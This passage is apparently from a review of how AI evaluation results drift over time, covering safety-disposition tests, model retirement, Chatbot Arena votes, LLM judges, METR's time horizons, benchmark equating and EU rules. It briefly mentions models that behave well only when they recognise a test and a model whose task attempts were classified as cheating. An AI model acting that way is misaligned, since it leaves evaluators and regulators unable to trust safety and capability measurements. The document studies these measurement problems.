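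This limit makes chained comparisons even weaker. Suppose each update makes a model 1 point less likely to give the safe answer. With a minimum detectable drift of 3 points, the test would detect the drop from any single update only about one time in seven. After six updates, the total loss would be 6 points, which a direct comparison with the original would almost certainly detect.

To check that the test could detect real change, Kaplan trained two small open models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. One of them, Qwen3.5-9B, can write out its reasoning before it answers. The table shows how much less often it turned down unnecessary power and resources than a copy trained only on correct advice.

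| Harmful share of the training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change with reasoning on (points) | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Change with reasoning off (points) | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |

The model trained on 75% harmful advice seemed unaffected with reasoning on, but with reasoning off the same weights gave the safe answer 30 percentage points less often. Companies often shorten or disable reasoning to save time and money, so a model could pass its safety test in one setting and fail in the setting that customers use. A reference score therefore has to include the reasoning setting along with the model's name.

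Kaplan compares the harmful versions with a copy trained on correct advice, to isolate the effect of the harmful content. But training on correct advice also weakened the models' safeguards. With reasoning off, Qwen's refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 31 percentage points after that training. The comparison in the table deliberately leaves out such losses. A regulator who wants to know how much a model has changed in total has to compare it with the original, which Kaplan also tested.

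An overall score can also hide drift. In a preliminary run covering seven dispositions, the fully harmful version's overall score fell by 2.6 points, well within the noise, while its score on power and resources fell by about 18. Kaplan dropped the dispositions that had barely changed and wrote new questions for the two that had changed, so that the later results did not depend on questions already known to show a large effect.

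Kaplan has not yet tried the method on a closed model or on a provider's own update. Running the same model on different servers changed its results by up to 3 points, so small differences between hosted versions may be hard to interpret. The questions look like test questions, so a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass. The classifier's mistakes largely cancel out if it makes the same ones before and after an update, which requires keeping the classifier unchanged.

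Earlier studies of changing models, including the one by Kirgis and colleagues, did not state the smallest change they could detect. Kaplan makes the same criticism of M. Z. Naser's 2026 study, which traced changes in moral values across released editions of 14 models. By contrast, Oliver, Crawley and colleagues (2026) found mostly stable moral profiles across six platforms in *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*. The two results need not conflict, since the studies used different models and methods, but without a stated detection limit it is hard to know how much change "mostly stable" could include.

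### What is lost when a provider retires a model

After a provider retires a model, researchers can still regrade its saved answers, but they cannot repeat a test to measure how noisy it was or run a bridge test between the old model and its replacement. Facchini could compare GPT-4.1 with its successor on the same day because OpenAI still offered both. For Google, DeepSeek and Mistral, the old model's results were a year older than the new one's, so any difference could come from the new model or from something else that changed during that year. Facchini also could not give Gemini 2.0 Flash the five business ideas added in October 2026, because Google had shut it down in June.

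Notice periods determine how long customers have to make such comparisons. Facchini examined the public documents of the five developers and Together AI. The table lists Together AI instead of DeepSeek because Together AI hosted the DeepSeek model that Facchini used.

| Company | Stated notice for standard models | What happened in practice |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for GPT-4.1 |
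| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months for Mistral Large 2411 |
| Google | None | About 3.5 months for Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | Facchini found only a removal date for DeepSeek V3.1 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Fable 5.1 is still available, until at least September 2027 |

In the two cases where Facchini could compare the promised notice with the actual notice, the company gave half of what it had promised. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI gave no reason for the shorter notice. None of the contracts guaranteed that a particular model would remain available or unchanged. Anthropic's 60-day notice period, for example, appears in its documentation but not in its commercial terms. Facchini read only public documents, and large customers may have negotiated better terms.

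Even six months would not cover the year for which a New York audit can serve as evidence. But it would give an auditor time to run the old and new models side by side, if someone had planned the test before the retirement notice arrived.

A company that keeps a model's weights can bring the model back. Kirgis and colleagues describe how many users protested when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, and how the company quickly restored GPT-4o for paying customers. It did so for customers who missed the model's personality, but researchers who need an old model for comparison are unlikely to have the same influence.

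Anthropic has promised to preserve its models' weights for as long as the company exists, the only such promise in Facchini's comparison. This prevents the permanent loss of a reference point, but Anthropic could keep the weights without letting outsiders test them. Researchers would also need the old safety filters, default settings and instructions to reproduce what users experienced. Open models are more likely to remain available to researchers. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so people with enough computing power can still run V3.1 even though Together AI has withdrawn it, but their setup may not match the one Facchini audited.

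## Chatbot Arena and judges whose standards change

When users complain that a chatbot has got worse, the provider may have changed the model while keeping its name, or the users may have become harder to please. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, separated these two explanations using votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare language models.

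A visitor to Chatbot Arena writes a prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor can vote for either answer, declare a tie, or vote that "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Picking the better answer is a relative judgment that requires only the two answers on the screen, but calling both bad is an absolute judgment because the visitor has to compare them with some idea of what is good enough.

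Chen and colleagues analysed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of frozen models. Each model was either a dated version, such as gpt-4-0613, or an open model with published weights. The researchers left out 23 model names that could refer to different versions over time.

### A threshold that can move

In the study's model of a vote, a visitor perceives quality q₁ in one answer and q₂ in the other, and accepts an answer only if its quality reaches a threshold r. The visitor votes "both are bad" if

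max(q₁, q₂) < r.

Suppose a visitor with a threshold of 55 points values the answers at 60 and 50. The visitor picks the first answer. If the threshold later rises to 65, the visitor rejects both answers but still prefers the first. If the threshold stays at 55 but the visitor reads more closely, they might notice a mistake, mark the first answer down to 52 and also reject both. Chen and colleagues count either change as becoming pickier. But rejections could also rise for reasons unrelated to the visitor, such as harder prompts.

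The overall share of "both are bad" votes cannot reveal a rising threshold, because the site kept adding better models. Chen and colleagues therefore compared each pair of models only with itself:

chance of a "both are bad" vote on pair p in month t = αₚ + βt

Here αₚ is a separate starting level for each pair, which accounts for how good the pair's two models are, and β is the average monthly change within pairs.

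### Harsher verdicts on the same models

The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1%, and within a given pair of models it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs received at least 50 votes in each of two periods, mid-to-late 2023 and February to August 2024. The share rose in all fourteen, and their combined share went from 15.5% to 23.3%.

The total rise is less certain. The study puts the share in August 2024 at 17.8 points above its May 2023 level, but few pairs lasted that long. Visitors cast 92% of the votes in 2024, and a typical vote concerned a pair that was on the site for only about two months. The long-run figure therefore combines many short, overlapping comparisons, and an error in one carries over into the next. Among the few pairs with votes spanning at least six months, the rise was slower, at 1.10 points a month.

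From January to August 2024, visitors who picked a winner chose the stronger model of the pair about two-thirds of the time. That share showed no trend, while "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. The stronger model's share had fallen by as much as 9 points during 2023, when there were few votes, so the evidence for a stable ranking covers only 2024.

The rise did not come only from harsher people joining the site. Among 24,508 voters whose visits spanned at least a month, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 points a month, and it also rose when the same voter judged the same pair again more than a month later. Newcomers became harsher too. With each later month of arrival, a person's first vote on a given pair was 1.25 points more likely to be "both are bad". In generational amnesia, newcomers accept a poorer environment as normal, whereas these newcomers seem to have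 arrived with higher standards than their predecessors.

### Harder prompts, changed serving or a new interface

Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis in ways that should have shrunk the rise if something other than the voters had caused it.

| Possible cause | Test | Rise per month (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | All votes on frozen pairs | 1.71 |
| Harder prompts | Adjust for language, code, maths and seven difficulty tags | 1.63 |
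| Harder prompts | Use only easy English prompts without follow-ups | 1.30 |
| Changed serving | Use only dated OpenAI and Anthropic versions | 1.41 |
| Changed serving | Use only models with stable answer length | 1.16 |
| New interface | Measure only between the 11 major changes to the voting page | 2.61 |
| New interface | Measure only between all 56 changes to the page | 1.03 |

The rise persisted in every test, but each test has gaps. The data don't include the text of prompts or answers, so the researchers relied on tags that a language model had assigned to each prompt. They calculated that prompt features would have to explain about twelve times as much of the variation in votes as the recorded features do to account for the whole trend.

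Changes in how providers served the models are harder to dismiss as an explanation, because answer length reveals only some of what a provider can change in a dated version. Only 8 of the 40 models checked had stable answer length. Answers from Claude 3 Opus, a dated version, became about 3% shorter each month, even after the researchers adjusted for the opposing model and the prompt's length and language. The rise was also smaller among the stable models than in the full data. Serving changes may therefore explain part of the rise, although the stable models could differ from the others in other ways.

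The site identified voters by network address, which weakens the evidence on individual voters. Several people in an office can share one address, and one person can use several. The voters were also volunteers with an interest in comparing AI, so the general public's standards may have changed at a different rate. The data end on 14 August 2024, so they cannot show whether standards kept rising when much stronger models appeared.

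The cause of the pickiness is also unknown. Better AI may have raised people's expectations, but the average quality of the models on the site rose almost in a straight line over those months, so anything else that grew steadily would fit the data equally well. Meeting a strong model in one vote did not make a visitor harsher in the next, which rules out a large immediate contrast effect.

### Subtracting the shared drift

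Of the eighteen frozen models with enough votes for separate analysis, seventeen showed a significant rise in "both are bad" votes. Someone who tracked each model on its own would have concluded that those seventeen had deteriorated, although none had changed.

To correct for this, Chen and colleagues estimated, for each model, how much harsher verdicts had become each month on pairs that did not include it. They then subtracted those monthly effects from the model's own results. The average trend fell from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month, although three models still showed a significant rise and one a significant fall.

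To correct its complaint rate in the same way, a company could ask people each month to judge unlabelled answers from its chatbot and from several frozen models.

| | January | June | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints about the frozen models | 20% | 25% | +5 |
| Complaints about the company's chatbot | 12% | 18% | +6 |
| Company's chatbot after correction | 12% | 13% | +1 |

The frozen models did not change, so the company attributes their 5-point rise to the judges or the prompts and subtracts it from the chatbot's June rate. The chatbot has become slightly worse, but most of the extra complaints come from the change in judges or prompts. If the chatbot's raw complaint rate had stayed at 12%, the corrected figure for June would be 7%, an improvement that the raw rate would have hidden.

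The subtraction assumes that harsher judging adds the same number of points to every model's rate. That was roughly true on Arena, where the rise was 1.63 points a month for the weakest third of pairs and 1.75 for the strongest. It cannot be true everywhere, since a chatbot with a 3% complaint rate in June would have a corrected rate of −2%. The company would then need frozen models with complaint rates closer to its chatbot's.

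If people now depend on chatbots for more serious work, their higher standards are justified, and a company that looks only at the corrected rate will miss their dissatisfaction. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend publishing both the corrected and uncorrected rates. They also note that frozen models still receive new prompts, so a saved set of prompts and answers would be a stricter reference.

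### Why a ranking cannot show whether AI is getting safer

Since relative judgments were more stable, it might seem best to rely on them alone. But a ranking contains no information about the overall level. Arena-style ratings predict how often model A will beat model B from the difference between their ratings:

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

Adding 100 points to every model's rating leaves every prediction the same, so Chen and colleagues had to fix the scale by giving gpt-4-0613 a rating of 1000.

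Suppose three chatbots give dangerous advice in 1%, 2% and 4% of conversations. If all three rates doubled or halved, their safety ranking would stay the same. A regulator who saw only the ranking could not tell whether the chatbots had become more dangerous or safer.

Keeping frozen models in the ranking solves part of the problem, because improved newer models will beat them more often. By the study's ratings, a model drawn from the August 2024 votes had an expected score of 78% against one drawn from May 2023. Yet the site-wide share of "both are bad" votes, which are absolute judgments, barely changed, from 19.4% in May 2023 to 20.6% in August 2024, because the models and the voters' standards had risen together.

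Even then, the improvement is in what Arena's voters preferred, which may not be what was safest. If experts compared models for safety instead, a regulator could use a frozen model to check whether newer ones were safer. To find out whether they were safe enough, the regulator would still need an absolute measure, such as the rate of dangerous answers under a fixed definition.

### When the judge is a language model

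Language models that grade answers can also become harsher or more lenient from one version to the next. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models grade the same 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam on a scale from 0 to 1000. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave them 133 points less on average than Sonnet 4.5, which had given 45 points more than Sonnet 4. If a school had upgraded its grader from 4.5 to 4.6, its scores would have dropped steeply even if its students were writing as well as before.

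The usual check on a machine judge is its correlation with human scores, which, like a ranking, ignores the overall level of the scores. All 12 judges had similar correlations, between 0.47 and 0.56, although their average scores differed by up to 219 points. When Sunkavalli adjusted each version's scores using 100 essays that people had graded, the false decline disappeared on average, and the error was at most about 13 points in most cases.

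Adjusting a new judge's scores by a single amount does not always work. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) tested three upgrades on a fixed set of machine-learning research proposals. The new Qwen judge was more lenient with weak and strong proposals alike. Adjusting its average helps, and they recommend doing so in such cases. The new Gemma judge was harsher on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. No single subtraction can correct a shift like this, so they recommend rescoring the old material or keeping the old judge. The new Mistral judge gave 93% of proposals the same score, though it wrote a different explanation for each, and they recommend not using a new judge like this at all. They estimate that about 200 test gradings are enough to tell which case applies.

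A judge may also change without an announced upgrade. Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, used GPT-4o to judge an AI agent that learned which of 11 answering styles won approval. Liu measured how strongly habits learned on text tasks carried over to visual ones, on a scale where zero means no carry-over and anything above 0.5 counts as strong. The average over eight runs was 1.18 in May 2026, but all eight runs in June gave exactly zero, even though the procedure and the dated model name were the same.

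Liu's evidence for blaming a silent update to GPT-4o is thin. Liu reached the model through an intermediary, which could have changed something, and the strong effect returned on 27 June through a different service. Eight results of exactly zero could also come from a technical fault that stopped the agent from learning. Each batch used newly generated answers, so the results can't separate a change in the judge from a change in the answers. If Liu had saved the May answers and graded them again in June, any large change in the verdicts would have pointed to GPT-4o or the service providing it.

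The double scoring that Gong and colleagues recommend also helps when a company has changed both its chatbot and its judge within a year, as in this example.

| | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's answers | 80 | 72 |
| This year's answers | 84 | 76 |

The company's published score would fall from 80 to 76, even though both judges rate this year's answers 4 points higher than last year's. The score falls because the new judge is 8 points harsher on both sets. If the provider has retired the old judge, the company can no longer get that judge's score of 84 for this year's answers. It can still correct for the 8-point shift measured on last year's answers, but it cannot check that the same shift applies to this year's. Sunkavalli ran into this problem when the provider cut off access to Sonnet 4 partway through the study.

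Before blaming the new judge for a difference, the company should also run the old judge twice. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) had one pinned version of GPT-4.1 compare the same answers to 500 prompts twice. The total score moved by about one point, but the verdict changed on 21.2% of the prompts. Testing too often also causes false alarms. Li found that a common industry method, which repeats a significance test after every new grade, raised an alarm in 75% of runs where nothing had changed.

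Human grades are the usual standard for checking a machine judge, but the Arena results suggest that human grades can drift too. If a company replaces its 2023 grades with new ones from stricter graders, an unchanged machine judge will appear to have become lenient. Asking the new graders to regrade some of the old answers would reveal the difference in strictness.

Changes of this kind affect AI companies' own safety reports. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) warns that policies, graders and datasets change, so readers should generally not compare its scores directly with those in earlier reports. For its main test of disallowed content, OpenAI therefore lists the new models beside the previous ChatGPT model. Readers can compare each release fairly with the last one, but they cannot join the tables from successive reports into a longer series. They could if OpenAI also retested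 the same older, frozen model for every report.

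## METR's revised time horizons and the recalibration of benchmarks

OpenAI's safety scores don't form a long series because the company changes its tests between reports. METR, a nonprofit research group that measures what AI models can do, had a similar problem in January 2026. It changed both the tasks and the software behind one of the most widely cited measures of AI progress, and re-estimated fewer than half of the models it had already tested. The measure concerns ability rather than harm, but regulators need the same kind of series to notice models slowly becoming capable of dangerous work.

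### From task length to time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, with length measured by how long a human expert needs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure to express AI performance in terms of human work. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages their successful times. Where it has no reliable human times, it uses estimates. Each model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to its passes and failures:

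p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With h = 4 hours and β = 1, the predicted success rate is 50% on four-hour tasks, 80% on one-hour tasks and 20% on 16-hour tasks.

A four-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take human experts, not how long a model works. It also doesn't mean that the model can do anything a person does in four hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the test tasks have clearer goals and need less background knowledge than most jobs. Length is also only a rough guide to difficulty. On tasks that take experts between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 passed about a third every time, failed about a third every time and had mixed results on the rest. The estimate therefore depends heavily on which tasks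 METR includes at each length.

### The January 2026 revision

METR's tasks were becoming saturated, with the best models passing so many that the results barely distinguished between them. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and edited 53, raising the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only 5 of them. Most of the removals and edits dealt with confusing instructions, scoring errors or loopholes that models could exploit.

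METR also replaced its in-house test software, Vivaria, with Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. It re-estimated the time horizons of only 14 of its 33 models. Some of the others were no longer available, some needed major changes to the software that lets a model use tools, and some had been too weak at release to affect the trend. The table shows seven of the new estimates.

| Model | Old horizon (minutes) | New horizon (minutes) | Change |
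|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

METR's time horizon estimates fell for the older models and rose for the newer ones. On the old tasks, the November version of GPT-4 had a horizon 57% longer than the March version, but on the new tasks the two were almost equal. Most of the revisions are small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates. GPT-5's new 95% confidence interval, for example, runs from 117 to 480 minutes.

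To find out whether the tasks or the software had caused the changes, METR ran a few models in all four combinations. These are o3's horizons in minutes:

| | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Vivaria | 94 | 116 |
| Inspect | 78 | 119 |

The new tasks raised o3's horizon with both the old and new software. The new software lowered it by 16 minutes on the old tasks but made almost no difference on the new ones, so the published increase came from the tasks. METR concluded that the software explained a relatively small share of the changes in general. METR could make this comparison because o3 was still available. It tested o1-preview and one version of GPT-4 on the new tasks, using the old software, shortly before their provider withdrew them.

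### A trend line made from two tests

METR summarises progress by how long the best models' time horizon takes to double. For models released since 2023, the revision shortened this doubling time from 165 days to 131, which raises the implied yearly growth from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold. The models themselves had not changed, and the old and new estimates used similar though not identical sets of models. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them.

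Over the whole period since 2019, however, the doubling time stayed at 196 days. METR had no new estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so it combined their old estimates with new ones for later models. A trend line that mixes results from two tests can show a growth rate that neither test would give on its own.

| Source of the estimates | 2020 model (minutes) | 2024 model (minutes) | Doublings | Doubling time |
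|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old test for both | 1 | 16 | 4 | 12 months |
| New test for both | 0.5 | 32 | 6 | 8 months |
| Old test for 2020, new test for 2024 | 1 | 32 | 5 | 9.6 months |

If the 2020 model is no longer available, an analyst can calculate only the first and last rows. Progress then seems to have sped up, but only because the test changed halfway along the trend line.

METR's mixed line happened to have the same slope as the old one, so someone who looked only at the long-run figure would think the revision had made no difference. If GPT-3 had lost half its horizon on the new tasks, as one version of GPT-4 did, the long-run line would have been steeper too. METR labels the line as a hybrid and reports the figures since 2023 separately, so readers can at least find the series break.

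An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount does not affect the doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tried different ways of handling uncertainty in the human completion times, and none changed the doubling time by more than 10%. The horizons were much less certain, since a plausible systematic error in those times could more than double or halve them. But the January revision shortened the doubling time by 21%, because it moved the horizons of older and newer models in opposite directions.

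Increasing a time horizon by the same multiple can also be harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models made the easier increase between GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, so the scale itself may explain some of the fast growth in those years.

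### The March correction and the 16-hour limit

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. The old procedure penalised large values of β, which made every curve too flat. A very capable model passes most of the tasks, so its curve falls to 50% only near the longest ones, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on earlier ones. METR could apply it to both old and new models by refitting the results it already had, without running any model again.

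Because the best models fail so few tasks, other reasonable choices also change the estimates. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, but this fell to 9 hours when METR altered the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, even though the altered results were better. Without the occasional failure on an easy task, the fitted curve became steeper and fell to 50% success at a shorter task length.

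METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already described the expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated. Cotra (2026) gave the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

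The scoring rule can matter even more than the tasks. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it had to decide how to count attempts it classified as cheating. According to a July 2026 eWeek article, the model's time horizon was 11.3 hours if those attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. An oversight body that changed this rule between two models could create a huge rise or fall in the measured horizon.

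METR published another update on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of these, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Open-ended tasks postpone saturation, but they rely more on human judges, whose standards can drift, as happened with Chatbot Arena's visitors.

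### How to equate two tests

Exam boards also have to replace questions while keeping results comparable. They use a procedure called equating, which often relies on repeating some questions, known as anchor items, from the old exam in the new one. If this year's students do as well as last year's on the repeated questions but worse on the rest, the new questions are probably harder.

With AI, a frozen model can serve as the anchor by taking both tests. Say an unchanged model scores 80 on the old test and 68 on the new one. A new model then scores 74 on the new test. Compared with the published 80, this looks like a loss of 6 points, but the unchanged model's drop shows that the new test is 12 points harder. On the same test, the new model beats the old one by 74 − 68 = 6 points. Its score on the old scale would be

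74 + (80 − 68) = 86.

The 6-point gain comes from a direct comparison, so it depends only on the old model being unchanged and both models being tested under the same conditions. It could still be due to chance, because on a 200-question test each of these scores has a standard error of about 3 points, and the standard error of their difference is about 4.5 points if the errors are independent.

The converted score of 86 needs stronger assumptions. Both tests must measure the same ability, and the new test must be 12 points harder for the new model as well as for the old one. A second anchor can check this. If a weaker frozen model scored 50 on the old test and 26 on the new one, the new test was 24 points harder for that model. A straight line through the two anchors gives

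old-scale score = 31.4 + 0.714 × new score,

which converts 74 to 84.3. METR's revision would also have defeated a single correction, because it more than halved one horizon and raised another by 55%.

### What leaked questions do

Anchor items, the questions repeated from an earlier test, are useful only if models have not seen them in training. Suppose the old model is no longer available, so testers have to rely on these repeated questions. The old model scored 80 on them. The new model is no better, but it scores 95 because it saw them during training. It scores 74 on the fresh questions, which it has not seen.

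The testers would conclude that the fresh questions are 21 points harder than the repeated ones, when the true difference is 6. They would then convert every later score of 74 on the fresh questions to 95 instead of 80, even for models that never saw a leaked question. Retiring the leaked questions afterwards would not fix the scale. If the testers had kept the old model, they could have run it on the fresh questions, seen that it also scored 74, and detected the problem.

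Frozen models offer less protection if the old test leaked before they were trained. In the earlier example, the frozen model might have scored only 72 on the old test if no questions had leaked. The new test would then be 4 points harder rather than 12, and the new model's score on the old scale, corrected for the leak, would be 78. The 6-point gain on the new test would still be valid.

Scoring a model with and without the public tasks can reveal leakage. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and excluding them usually changes a model's horizon by 5–10%. For Opus 4.6, it cut the horizon by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. A drop that large could indicate leakage, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. Most of the gap came from a few machine-learning tasks in which the goal is to improve a program's performance, and Opus 4.6 generally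 does well on tasks of that type. METR suspects that the drop reflects how much a few tasks can affect the estimate, rather than leakage.

### One continuous scale or a new one for each version

METR lists the estimates from its original tasks and from the January revision as two separate series. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, instead puts many benchmarks on one continuous scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index combines 41 benchmarks and uses results from models tested on several of them to estimate which are harder.

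The method comes from item response theory, which educational researchers developed to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates models near that difficulty. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. A computer estimates C, D and α from the scores.

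This makes it possible to compare models that have no useful test in common. For example, today's best models may have saturated an old benchmark, while older models fail a new one completely. If α is 0.1 for both benchmarks and an intermediate model scores 80% on the old one and 20% on the new one, the new benchmark is about 28 points harder. A recent model that scores 80% on the new benchmark is then about 28 points above the intermediate model, and an early model that scores 20% on the old benchmark is about 28 points below it. The recent model is therefore about 55 points above the early one.

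Such a link is also a chained comparison, so an error in it affects every comparison that relies on it. If leaked questions had raised the intermediate model's score on the old benchmark from 60% to 80%, the estimated gap between the benchmarks would be about 10 points too large. If many models link the same benchmarks, one bad score matters less, but widespread leakage would still distort the scale.

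As with Arena's ratings, the formula does not fix the scale, so Epoch AI anchors it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes a rough plan to keep those values as new benchmarks are added. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of computer-science research tasks, uses one anchor for its index, setting the model Kimi K2.7 at zero. It defines 10 points as one unit on the logistic scale, so a 10-point gain multiplies a model's odds of passing a task by about 2.7.

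Epoch AI's index fixes the scores of two anchor models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, but new benchmark data can change the scores of other models. If GPT-5's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 2 units on the logistic scale and new benchmarks stretch it to 3, the index still reports a lead of 20 points. The gap between two other models that stay 1 unit apart then shrinks from 10 points to about 7. Anyone who quotes the index therefore needs to record the date of the edition as well as the score.

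Its great advantage is that the series can continue after individual benchmarks saturate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the underlying method and proposes using it to detect a sudden acceleration in AI progress. METR's separate versions keep the old results intact and make a change of test easier to see, but readers have to connect the versions themselves through the few models that appear in both.

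A joint scale also combines different abilities into one number, which can hide a change in one of them, as Kaplan's overall score did. Epoch AI publishes separate scores for mathematics and software engineering. An oversight body using this method for safety would need a separate scale for each harm.

### Who maintains safety tests

Developers of safety benchmarks rarely do this sort of maintenance, judging from the few who have described their practice. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five people who had built benchmarks on subjects such as mental health, bias and toxic language. The developers knew about leakage and saturation, but only one regularly updated a benchmark. He assumed that models would soon be trained on any prompt he published, and estimated an expiry date for each dataset. The other four had not updated their benchmarks since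 publication and did not plan to.

They lacked time, money and a reason to do it. One had intended to keep improving his benchmark but never found out whether anyone was using it. Another, who worked on mental health, had trouble getting new data. Li and colleagues also point out that the field has no agreed rules for revising or retiring a benchmark. Software libraries have version numbers and notices that warn users when support will end, but researchers can keep citing a benchmark for years without such a warning.

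The interviewees with industry experience evaluated their own systems with internal tests rather than published benchmarks. These tests were built from user logs, user feedback and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. They change constantly, so they can cover a new harm quickly. But companies rarely share them, and an outsider who sees only an improved score cannot tell whether the model became safer or the test became easier.

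Five interviews are too few to establish how common these habits are, especially since the researchers recruited participants through social media and their own contacts. Li and colleagues recommend that companies and academics agree on conditions for revising or retiring a benchmark, such as saturation or a growing mismatch with real use. They also suggest that standards bodies such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology collect information on which benchmarks people use, so that developers know whether a benchmark is worth maintaining.

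Saturation alone may be a poor reason to retire a safety test. If every current model refuses 99% of a set of dangerous requests, the test can no longer rank the models, but a later model that refused only 90% would stand out. The test can still detect such a decline as long as its questions have not leaked. Saturation is worse for a measure of dangerous ability, such as a time horizon, because the worrying change is an increase, which saturated scores cannot show.

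### When the meaning of harm changes

A test can also stop being valid even if its questions stay secret and models still find it difficult. Li and colleagues cite work by Chiara Di Bonaventura and others on hate speech, whose targets, wording and meaning within particular communities change over time. A fixed set of examples cannot reflect these changes, so a model can keep its score while missing newer forms of abuse.

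Imagine a model that screens posts and catches 95% of the hateful ones in a 2022 test. By 2026, 40% of hateful posts use new coded terms, and the model catches only half of those. It still scores 95% on the old test, but its real detection rate is

0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 50% = 77%.

A successor catches 85% of the 2026 posts, 8 points more than the old model catches of the same posts. Users still see more of the abuse than they did in 2022, because 15% of hateful posts now get through instead of 5%.

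Equating would attribute the old model's fall from 95% to 77% to a harder test and add 18 points to the successor's score. That adjustment suits an exam whose new questions are harder, but here the extra difficulty comes from the real conditions the model has to work in. The company should report the successor's unadjusted 85% to show how much abuse it catches, and the old model's 77% on the same posts to show how much the new model has helped.

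## The EU Code of Practice and rules that compare a model with earlier ones

Benchmark scores can also determine how closely outsiders examine a new model. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a developer may skip some safety checks for a model that is hardly more capable than an earlier one with acceptable risks. Whether the earlier model works as a fixed reference or a rolling baseline depends on how easily the developer can replace it with a newer one.

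The code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Independent experts drafted it, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories.

The comparison rules are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which applies only to the most advanced models. Before releasing one, a company must identify the model's systemic risks (large-scale risks that arise from the most advanced capabilities), analyse them, decide whether they are acceptable and reduce them if they are not. It must always consider four risks: loss of human control, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. The company describes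 the results in a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these rules.

### Safe reference models and similarly safe models

Companies make the comparison separately for each risk, so a model can qualify on cyberattacks but not on manipulation. An earlier model can be a "safe reference model" for a risk if it meets three conditions:

- It was on the market before the chapter's publication, or it has completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has received its Model Report.
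- The company knows enough about its design, capabilities and safety measures.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

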